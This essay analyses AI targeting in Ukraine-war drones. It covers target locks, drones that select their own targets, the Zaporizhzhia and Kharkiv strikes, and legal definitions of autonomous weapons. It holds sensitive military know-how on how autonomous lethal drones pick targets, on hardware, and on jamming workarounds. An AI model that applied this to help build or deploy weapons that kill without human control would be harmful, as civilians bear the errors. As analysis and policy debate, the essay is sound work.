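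Hits are difficult to count. NORDA's chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, told Reuters in 2024 that the company could not always confirm strikes visually because of the jamming around valuable targets, though he was sure of hits on three tanks. The attacks in which the lock should help most are therefore also the hardest to verify. A hit rate also measures only whether the drone struck what the pilot marked, so a strike on a civilian truck counts as a hit if the pilot marked it.

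Several users rate the drones less highly than the makers do. When developers told Forbes that their drones hit 80% of the time, Michael replied that a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could do as well. A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, which flies Bumblebees, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. Quality also varies between makers. According to DW, Ukrainian soldiers reported a low hit rate and many crashes in 2025 tests of the HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing. Helsing rejected the reports and called its first results "encouraging".

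An accurate success rate can quickly go out of date. In Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*, the head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point says that the success rate of its long-range FP-1 drone started at about 70% and fell to 10% as Russian air defences adapted. That rate isn't comparable with the FPV figures because it includes surviving a flight of many hundreds of kilometres. But FPV success rates can also change with jammers, cameras and pilots' skills, and Makarchuk's baseline of 30–50% is now more than two years old.

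A lock probably helps a good deal under heavy jamming, and probably helps inexperienced pilots most. The public evidence doesn't support a specific estimate of how much it helps.

### From a few thousand drones to every drone

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. NORDA had sold 15,000 units of its targeting software by autumn 2024. By the end of 2025 NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules to frontline units, and X-Drone says it had provided over 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. By then Ukraine was making several million drones a year, and The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common.

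In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale, and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. Both armies had put their effort into fibre-optic drones instead. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, told the institute that the technology was still "raw", that quadcopters had trouble homing in on moving targets, and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by Euromaidan Press also called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with a vehicle on uneven ground.

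This was probably an accurate description of the average drone at the time, but the best drones could already do more. Pilots told The New York Times that a Bumblebee had stopped a moving Russian supply truck in January 2025, and that in April it had taken hits from two Bumblebees to disable a moving armoured vehicle that carried its own jammer.

Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing middle-strike drones. He considers the jamming problem "largely" solved. The manufacturer who was critical in 2025 had made an exception for fixed-wing drones, on which he said terminal guidance normally worked, and much of the growth has been in drones of that type. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* describes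 attacks on trucks, fuel tankers and railway wagons as far as 150 miles behind the front. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports President Zelensky's announcement in May 2026 that Ukraine had quadrupled its mid-range strikes. More drones and better intelligence must account for some of that increase.

Russia's use is harder to measure. Russia introduced machine vision on the Lancet-3 in 2023. Hambling later wrote that the early faults seemed to have been solved and that crews used the target lock in about a third of attacks. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of a cheaper drone, the Tyuvik, which they say flies itself to a target the operator has chosen.

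Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its forces now use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones, and the state's online marketplace offers 46 AI products, including terminal guidance modules. The ministry wants every frontline drone to have such capabilities. The figure of 70 counts each type of system once, whether a single unit is testing it or 50,000 drones carry it. The ministry doesn't say what share of frontline drones has the equipment today.

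Cost should not be the main obstacle. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs between $50 and $100. Ukraine said in 2024 that it could build four million drones in a year, and fitting them all at $100 each would cost $400 million. Performance in difficult conditions is a bigger question. For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watched The Fourth Law test a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units already use. The pilot selected a target, a red flash confirmed the lock, and the drone flew itself towards a car. As in NORDA's demonstration a year earlier, an employee was driving the car along a dirt road, with no other traffic that could have disrupted the tracking.

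## Drones that choose the target themselves

In a drone with onboard target selection, software picks the target after launch. Nobody has to see the target, so the drone can fly the whole way without a radio link. A target lock, by contrast, can only follow an object, such as a truck, after a pilot has seen and marked it.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises President Zelensky, said in an interview relayed by Gwara Media (2026) that operators can show a drone's software what a warehouse looks like, send the drone in a certain direction and have it attack the first warehouse it comes to.

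### What people decide before launch

In Beskrestnov's example, people still choose the target class, the area, the launch time and the rule for attacking ("the first one"), but nobody confirms the particular warehouse.

| Decision | With a target lock | With onboard selection |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of object to attack | Commander and pilot, up to the moment of the lock | People, before launch |
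| Where to search | Pilot, during the flight | People, before launch |
| Which object to attack | Pilot, from live video | Software |
| Whether that object is a lawful target | People who can see it | Nobody at the time; people have to assume beforehand that any such object in the area is one |
| Whether to call off the attack | Pilot, if the link still works | Usually nobody, because there may be no link |

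The rule for attacking can matter as much as the quality of the detector. Suppose an army takes the detector from the earlier example, which finds 70% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones, and puts it on a drone programmed to attack the first vehicle it flags as military. In the town where one vehicle in 100 is military, the software flags about one vehicle in 37, and 74% of those it flags are civilian. An analyst at a headquarters could delete these false alarms, but the drone attacks the first vehicle flagged. In a town with no military vehicles, it would attack a civilian vehicle after passing about 50, on average. At the front, which most civilians have left, the same drone would pick a military vehicle 99.7% of the time, although the vehicle might belong to its own side.

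Separating soldiers from civilians therefore depends largely on the choice of area. Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, bases a proposal on this in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Commanders would divide the map into cells, rate the risk to civilians and friendly troops in each, and set a limit on autonomy there for a fixed period. In an empty cell, a drone with the right certificate could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a system with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need a human controller. The drone would store the boundaries in memory, so jamming could not remove them, and it would return to its most restrictive mode when the period ended.

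Armies already do something similar when they declare no-fire areas or "kill boxes", zones in which forces may attack for a limited time. The method depends on the rating still being right when the drone arrives. If a family comes back to the farmhouse for its belongings an hour after staff rated the cell as empty, the drone will still treat the cell as empty. Carey concedes that keeping the ratings right as the battle moves would be "the real work".

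### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them, a Molniya, exploded near the station and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old college student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The Molniya is a cheap attack drone that normally has a pilot. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had been controlling this one, as summarised in Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026).

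According to the newspaper's account, as The Insider relays it, operators had directed the drone to that station. Developers had trained its software to recognise propane tanks, and the software chose the aim point itself on the last stretch of the flight. The drone then failed to get round a building beside the station. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says it hit a wall.

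People made the first choice, which was to attack a petrol station in a city. Meduza and The Insider mention no military use of the station. A petrol station doesn't move, so whoever programmed the route could have known what stood there. Responsibility for sending an explosive drone to it does not depend on how the drone navigated the last few hundred metres.

The software's choice may have been correct in the narrow sense that the objects it picked were propane tanks. Nothing published suggests that it mistook a civilian object for a military one. The explosion happened where it did because the drone failed to fly round an obstacle, which is a different task from recognising a target. A more accurate detector would not have saved the three people, and a drone that flew better might have reached the tanks and killed more people.

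The difference a pilot would have made is harder to judge. A pilot watching live video could have seen people near the station and turned away, but one under orders to hit a petrol station might have carried on, and might have steered round the building more skilfully. The case is weak evidence about misidentification, but much better evidence that an army was willing to send a drone into a city with nobody able to call it off.

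### The evidence that software chose the aim point

The newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this and other Molniya drones. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians and the Western chips inside Russian weapons. But much of the evidence is physical, and outsiders could check some of it.

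| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six transmitted radio signals | No pilot was steering by radio | A drone can also fly to a place that people chose in advance, with no target selection |
| The computer held images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by matching the ground below to stored pictures | Navigation does not require the software to choose a target |
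| Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars | The drones had enough computing power to detect objects in video | The module is a general-purpose product for robots and cameras |
| Experts could read the code, which was not encrypted, and said it listed types of target | The software could recognise certain objects and attack them | The list doesn't record what the software detected on this flight |

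The code is the most important item, because the other findings would also fit a drone that only navigated by camera. But the Jetson was probably also meant to do more than navigate, because it is more powerful and expensive than navigation requires. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026), in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), explain that a cheaper computer the size of a credit card is enough for visual navigation, and that Russia already uses such a module, called Susanin, on Molniya drones.

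It is unclear whether any of the recovered wreckage came from the drone that killed people. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia module in each. According to Meduza, the newspaper's article shows no remains of the fatal drone. Meduza says the readable computer came from "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could mean the fatal drone or another one. Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and these would be the most likely source of a working module.

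It is reasonable to infer that the fatal drone carried the same equipment, because it was flying in a group and investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July. Direct proof would be a log or saved video frame from its last seconds showing a box around a propane tank, but nobody has published one. The point of impact can't serve as proof, because the drone hit the building first.

Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its products. It said it does not sell them in Russia, but that resellers make them widely available and it cannot track each one. Its confirmation does not extend to the Ukrainian interpretation of the software.

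The chip alone is not enough to show that a drone chooses its own targets. In 2025 a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, reported that the MS001, a new version of the Shahed attack drone, contained a Jetson Orin. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes him as calling the drone an "autonomous combat platform that sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". Yet in September 2026 Beskrestnov still said it was only a matter of time before Shaheds used AI to identify targets. The two men may have meant different versions, but their statements are hard to reconcile.

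Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the deaths were the first Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. But Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May, and Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) reported on 1 July that Beskrestnov had described a Molniya attacking a Ukrainian site without a pilot. If an earlier drone killed someone and left no readable computer behind, investigators would probably have recorded it as an ordinary strike.

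### The V2U and the attacks in Kharkiv

Ukraine's military intelligence agency had made the same claim about another Russian drone, the V2U, more than a year earlier, in June 2025. It said the V2U's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, adds that Russia was actively using the drone on the Sumy front, in the north-east. The V2U also had a Jetson Orin, mounted in a Chinese minicomputer.

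The V2U's parts leave more room for human involvement than the Molniya's. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes stored photographs of the terrain and a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile carrier. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* also lists a radio relay and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator could in principle have received pictures from the drone and confirmed its target wherever the mobile network worked, but the parts don't show whether any operator did so.

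On 4 May 2026 the mayor of Kharkiv, Ukraine, Ihor Terekhov, said that Russia had carried out 15 drone attacks on 11 petrol stations in the city in a week, using V2Us whose AI identified them. Gwara Media's *Russia attacks 11 gas stations in Kharkiv over week, mayor says* (2026) reports that Russia attacked some stations twice and that some drones fell nearby without exploding. Ukrinform's *Strikes on gas stations in Kharkiv and Chuhuiv* reports that regional prosecutors also named the V2U, as a preliminary finding, after strikes that injured two people in Kharkiv and the nearby city of Chuhuiv.

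According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026), Terekhov said that Russia had programmed the drones specifically to target petrol stations. People may have picked each of the 11 stations from a map and used the software only to recognise it on arrival, in which case the V2U would have done little more than navigate and steer. Or people may have given the drones a part of the city and let the software find any station there, in which case the V2U would have chosen which station to attack. It is unclear from the mayor's statement which happened.

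An attack on a petrol station is not by itself evidence of an autonomous drone either. Two days after the mayor spoke, Beskrestnov warned that Russia was also sending piloted FPV drones at petrol stations. Kyiv Post's *Russian Forces Increasingly Target Gas Stations With Long-Range FPV Drones* explains that crews fitted these drones with smaller explosive charges so they could fly 20 to 25 kilometres.

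Sources also disagree about how far Russia has got. Beskrestnov said in September that Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone "across the entire frontline", while The New York Times called the system experimental. Beskrestnov also dated the AI control of the V2U and the new Molniyas to 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what military intelligence said about the V2U in June 2025. The agency may have been describing a function that the V2U's makers had designed but that did not yet work reliably in combat.

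### The reported Ukrainian test

The best-known claim about Ukrainian drones choosing their own targets concerns a 2024 test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. The test became public only in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described it to New Scientist. According to him, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions in "Terminator mode", set to attack whatever they found in a certain area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone. The quadcopters sent back no video.

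The crews had no pictures from the attack, so they flew other drones into the area afterwards and found that "a couple of soldiers, and one truck" had been hit, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The outlet notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for these deaths. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that his company has not repeated the test.

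Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said the manufacturer had "confirmed" that autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers. "Confirmed" is too strong, because the developer was describing his own product and Kyiv has not confirmed his claim. Artillery and piloted drones were also killing people around Bakhmut, so attributing the bodies to the ten quadcopters would require pictures of the same ground from shortly before the attack, or fragments that matched the drones. Even if every reported hit was real, the hits would account for about three of the ten drones. The others might have crashed, missed or found nothing.

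Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to make his drones sound formidable. But he was describing something that defence ministry rules now forbid, and a developer who only wanted publicity could have made a less risky claim. The test is also technically plausible. Attacking everything is an easier task for the software than finding Russian tanks, because it does not have to tell one vehicle from another. Sparing civilians, Ukrainian soldiers and people trying to surrender then depends entirely on whoever decided that none were in the area.

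*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) points out that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception, because the side under attack could examine a computer from unexploded drones. Near Bakhmut, any drone remains would have fallen on or near Russian positions.

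### Ukraine's policy and Ukraine's tests

Officially, Ukraine leaves the final decision to a person. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* reports that Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, has denied that the country is developing fully autonomous weapons. In April 2026 he told the Associated Press, "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield" (*Ukraine bets on battlefield AI*). In the same interview, he said that the future belonged to autonomous systems and that AI could automate parts of the kill chain.

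Sources disagree about the rule behind this position. According to UNITED24 Media, current ministry rules ban full autonomy, and a person has to verify the target in the last stages of an interception. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's later article says Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage altogether. That cannot be right, because the ministry itself promotes modules that steer drones automatically at that stage. UNITED24 Media's version is more believable, but it leaves unclear whether "verify" means approving the particular object or only a type of target in an area.

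Later in the year, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, went further than Tsvok. He said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza, which relays the remark, adds that there had been no reports of deaths from those attacks. A test that involves attacking an enemy in occupied territory is also a combat use, even if the systems are few and unfinished. Ukraine could still truthfully say that it has not adopted such weapons as standard equipment, but it would be harder to deny that it is building them.

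Beskrestnov said in September that Ukraine had prototypes of AI-driven drones and had started using AI to search for targets before Russia did, but that Russia had scaled up the technology very fast. He said Ukraine's specialists had concentrated on finding hidden objects in reconnaissance video. In October, LB.ua published an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, under the headline "It is already impossible to stop the development". His company sells guidance modules for drones, so he has a commercial interest in that claim.

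Soldiers' descriptions are more ambiguous. Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) takes its title from a quotation, "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator," which sounds as if the drone selects the target itself. Another quotation in the report describes AI spotting a target a kilometre away, before the pilot can see it, and putting a square on it, so the pilot may still be the one who approves the attack. According to LB.ua, members of the Khartia Brigade said in March that the Bumblebee could work with or without a pilot, but "without a pilot" could refer to the flight after a lock.

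In interviews published that spring, people still described such weapons as something for the future, and Euromaidan Press ran one article under the headline "Killer robots don't exist yet". But they had existed since at least June 2025 if military intelligence was right about the V2U, and Ukraine had tried them a year before that if Kokhanovskyy is right. His account was not yet public when these people spoke, and some of them may have meant that no army had a reliable weapon of this kind in regular service.

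### Jamming and crews against friendly fire

The main military argument for onboard selection is that jammers along the front line can cut off a drone before its pilot locks onto a target. Carey cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the line where so many drones fly that any movement is close to suicidal. Jamming routinely cuts pilots' links to their drones in this zone.

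The argument is stronger for distant moving targets than for fixed or nearby ones. Software that matches the ground to a map can already take a drone to a fuel depot at known coordinates, but a truck 100 kilometres behind the front will have moved by the time the drone arrives. Molfar and AIN argue that to hit moving targets at such ranges, an army needs a satellite network such as Starlink, a chain of radio relays, or a drone that can find the target itself. Carey acknowledges that at shorter ranges, pilots can still choose the target by flying fibre-optic drones.

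Ukraine is also short of people and faces a larger enemy. Tsvok told AP that AI reduces the risk to Ukrainian soldiers. A crew that only had to launch drones could send several in the time it now takes to fly one, and would not have to keep transmitting, which could reveal its position to the enemy. Carey says Ukraine is moving towards fewer operators, each supervising more aircraft. He also says operators already report attacks coming faster than they can meaningfully review. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* warns that humans can remain nominally in control after the conditions for real control have gone.

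Carey concludes from this that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is "worse than none at all", because it makes the machine's judgement look like a human's. That is a real problem, but the conclusion goes too far, because even an imperfect check can remove many false flags. In the earlier example of the town, a hasty analyst who rejected only half of the false flags, along with 5% of the true ones, still raised precision from 26% to 40%.

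Friendly fire is the strongest reason for a commander to hold back from using these drones, whatever the commander thinks about the law. Carey notes that a single flight may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and an empty stretch of enemy territory. The drone's estimate of its own position drifts when it has no outside reference. If that estimate could be wrong by 500 metres and friendly trenches lie 300 metres from the edge of the search area, the drone may start searching for targets over its own side. Both armies drive the same models of tank, so the detector may not distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones, and without a communications link nobody can update the drone when a friendly unit moves.

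Molfar and AIN argue that unreliable identification matters little because Russia can build these weapons so cheaply, and in such numbers, that it could make up for even a 25% error rate. This holds if each error only wastes a drone. But if the errors are attacks on the wrong object, a thousand drones with that error rate would make 250 wrong attacks, and building more drones would add to them. An army that cares little about who is hit in an enemy city can accept such errors far more easily than one flying drones over its own towns and trenches, which may partly explain why Russia has moved faster.

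Ukraine's points scheme gives its crews another reason to keep the link to the drone, because a unit needs video to claim a strike and a drone without a link cannot send any.

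## Whether these systems count as autonomous weapons

The Molniya drone that exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had reportedly flown to a place that people chose, where its software picked the aim point. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a person or the software selects the target. Whether this drone meets them may therefore depend on whether its target is described as the station, which people selected before launch, or as one of the propane tanks, which the software selected.

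No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a category, but the label matters because governments and campaigners have proposed limits on weapons that meet a definition of the term. A commander who uses any other system has to follow the general law of armed conflict, but few rules beyond it.

### What "select" and "engage" mean

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This wording dates from January 2023, and the international lawyer Aurel Sari still treated it as current in August 2026 in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Together, the two definitions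 imply that selecting means determining which object, or which particular group of objects, the weapon will attack. Engaging means carrying out the attack. In a 2025 paper for the UN talks, the United States described engaging as using force to kill, injure, damage or destroy.

The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition without the semi-autonomous category. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". According to the paper, users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Whether users know this is a useful practical test. A pilot who has marked a truck knows what the drone is supposed to hit, but a crew that has sent a drone to look for trucks doesn't know which truck it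 will hit.

The UN definition comes from a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Their June 2026 draft covered a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. The group had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari would remove it again, because people always do part of the identifying when they write the target profile and decide how close a match must be. A state could point to that small contribution and argue that its weapon doesn't identify targets by itself.

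Selecting also implies a choice between alternatives. On Sari's account, a landmine doesn't select anything, since it reacts to whatever sets it off, and neither does a missile that flies to fixed coordinates. The Israeli Harpy does select, since it circles over an area, compares any radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile ones, and dives at the radar if a signal matches.

### Four systems under three definitions

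The table applies the definitions to four uses of computer vision from earlier sections. The UN column follows the text as the group's chair explained it on the last day of the experts' talks, in September 2026.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | UN experts' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video detection in DELTA | Not a weapon | No, it applies no force | No, it cannot engage |
| Strike planned in Maven and approved by an officer | Not autonomous; the weapon may be semi-autonomous | No, a person selected the target | No, people determined the specific target |
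| Drone following a target that the pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No, the pilot selected the target | No, for an attack on that target |
| Drone choosing among objects at a place people selected | Autonomous, unless an operator selected those objects as a specific group | Yes, if the software decides which object to strike | Yes, if people chose only a class; no, if they determined the particular group |

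The definitions agree on the first three rows, at least when the systems work as intended. In one case, a Lancet swerved away from an armoured vehicle and hit a pile of debris that nobody had selected. It seems more accurate to call that a tracking failure than a selection.

Drones with more than one mode are harder to classify. Members of Ukraine's Khartia Brigade have said that the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, said that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that basis, a drone with a mode for selecting targets itself is an autonomous weapon even when its pilot marks every target. But the same paragraph of the UN text excludes a system when the people planning the attack determine the specific target. The same drone would therefore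 probably count as an autonomous weapon in some attacks and not in others. That could work for rules about attacks, but a rule about manufacture or export would need a single answer for each model.

Manufacturers' labels don't determine whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon either. The Ukrainian defence ministry describes "middle strike" drones whose software recognises military equipment in a set area and places the tracking marker itself. If nobody approves the marker, those drones belong in the last row of the table, even though they steer towards the target in the same way as the drones in the third row.

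### When an area or a class counts as a target

Most of the disagreement about the last row is over the phrase "specific group of targets" in the UN text. In den Bosch said it means a group the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the software decides which members to attack, the weapon is autonomous.

Suppose reconnaissance has found six army trucks parked in a wood, and a commander sends a drone to hit any one of them. Under the UN text, the drone would not count as an autonomous weapon, because the six trucks are a specific group. If the commander instead orders it to attack any military truck between the river and the railway, the commander has chosen only a type of target and an area, so the drone is autonomous.

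The petrol station attack does not clearly fit either example. The attackers may have known which tanks were there and been willing to hit any of them, which would make the tanks a specific group. Or they may have sent the drone to attack anything that looked like a propane tank. The list of target types that experts reported finding in the code shows what the software could look for, but not what the planners knew about the site.

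Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia wanted to close this gap by changing the word order to "group of specific targets", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bangladesh argued that a person would then have to determine each target within the group. South Korea considered the change redundant, and the chair kept his word order.

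Ireland pointed out that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, a problem that neither version solves. If the six trucks drive off at 40 kilometres an hour, they could be 20 kilometres away after half an hour, on a road with other traffic. The drone's software would then have to work out which trucks were the original six, which is effectively selecting targets. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland and New Zealand supported the idea.

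### Two more years of talks

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the definition and the statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

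EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", perhaps because delegations put conflicting positions on record. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a treaty. Austria, which wanted the text to become the basis for a treaty, said at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve anything.

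By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting such negotiations at the review conference in November. But the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments made no commitment to binding rules.

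The September text is therefore the most widely accepted definition available, but it binds nobody.

### Where people have to be in control

Nearly every government in these talks says that people must keep control of weapons. Campaigners call for "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The UN drafts referred to judgement and control suited to the context, a phrase that delegations repeatedly criticised as vague. These differences in wording reflect a disagreement about which part of the process people have to control.

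The simplest approach is to consider only the final act. If a person chose the object and ordered the attack, the weapon isn't autonomous, however much software helped to find the object. Inspectors could check whether a weapon needs someone to select its target, but nobody can easily measure how much the software influenced an analyst. This approach also separates weapons from the information people use to aim them, so a gun doesn't count as autonomous just because a bad map led the gunner to shell the wrong village.

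But this test has the same weakness as the term "in the loop", because an officer who approves everything without looking passes it. The strike on the school in Minab would also pass if a person made the final decision, as the retired general David Petraeus believes one did.

Other critics look at the whole process and find that people can lose control well before anyone approves a strike. Sari's account of NATO's procedures supports this view, though he does not argue for it himself. He treats selection as a series of stages that each remove some candidates. When software carries out the early stages, the officer at the end never sees what it removed. Merging data from several sensors can also hide how weak the evidence is. Two reports that appear to confirm each other on the map may both come from one mislabelled video frame.

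People have always filtered targets for their commanders. A general in 1991 saw only the targets that analysts put forward, not the ones they had rejected. If filtering counts as selecting, most strikes by a modern army would involve an autonomous weapon, and the term would no longer distinguish the drone that nobody can call off. Critics are right that people can lose control in the earlier stages, and those stages should be regulated for that reason, but this doesn't justify calling everything in them a weapon.

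A third group of states and officers holds that commanders can exercise enough control in advance. Türkiye said in September that human control should not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) listed limits that commanders could set on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of attacks. Under the draft, the weapon should also be unable to change its mission significantly without a person, and people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should disable itself.

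Naval defence is the strongest example of this approach. The American Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980. People decide when to switch it on, and it can then detect, track and shoot down an incoming missile without an operator's input. An object flying at a warship at the speed of a missile is very unlikely to be civilian, and the crew could die if the gun had to wait for approval. Similar reasoning may apply to a drone that hunts tanks for ten minutes over a stretch of front that civilians have left.

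Limits set in advance work only if they still suit the situation when the weapon attacks, and this quickly becomes harder to ensure as the limits widen. Increasing the radius of a permitted area from one kilometre to five expands it from about three square kilometres to about 79, so someone would have to know where civilians were across 25 times as much ground. Advance limits are also easy to abuse if every government sets its own standard. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what forms human control takes. By that standard, Russia could say that people were in command at Zaporizhzhia, since they reportedly chose the station and the kind of object to hit.

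### What people can judge before launch

The law of armed conflict provides a more definite test than the word "control" because it specifies judgements that someone has to make. Attackers can make some of these judgements in advance.

| Rule | Before launch | At the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether a class, such as tanks, is military; how close a match the software needs | Whether this object belongs to the class, and whether its crew is surrendering |
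| Proportionality | The reach of the blast, the usual number of civilians nearby, the most harm the commander would accept | Who is beside this object now, and what destroying it would achieve |
| Precautions | The weapon, area and hour; a time limit; a way to stop the attack | Whether anything has changed that should stop it |

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his paper, Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. A pilot who marks a truck can do all four before the weapon locks on. Someone who launches a Harpy can decide beforehand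 that hostile radars are military, but the weapon has to find a radar and confirm the match. Sari writes that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of a sensor is a launcher.

The ICRC holds that a machine may never make the legal determinations. Because nobody intervenes after activation, it wants users to be satisfied when they activate the weapon that every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. Sari objects that users have nothing to assess at that stage because the weapon hasn't found a target. He adds that the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, and with these weapons only the machine can do so. He argues that the ICRC's principle, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

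Sari is right that some checking has to happen after launch, but that doesn't mean a machine can do it well enough. He accepts that current systems are widely thought to be unable to judge proportionality. A commander can therefore either require a person's approval before the weapon attacks, which needs a radio link and takes time, or have the weapon break off whenever its attack might harm civilians or civilian property.

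Sari considers breaking off an attack the least demanding option technically, but for a small drone with a camera it depends on some of the things that detectors do worst. Detectors miss people far more often than vehicles, and an image without detection boxes is not evidence that a place is empty. A drone programmed to spare a truck if anyone is standing beside it would still attack whenever it failed to detect that person.

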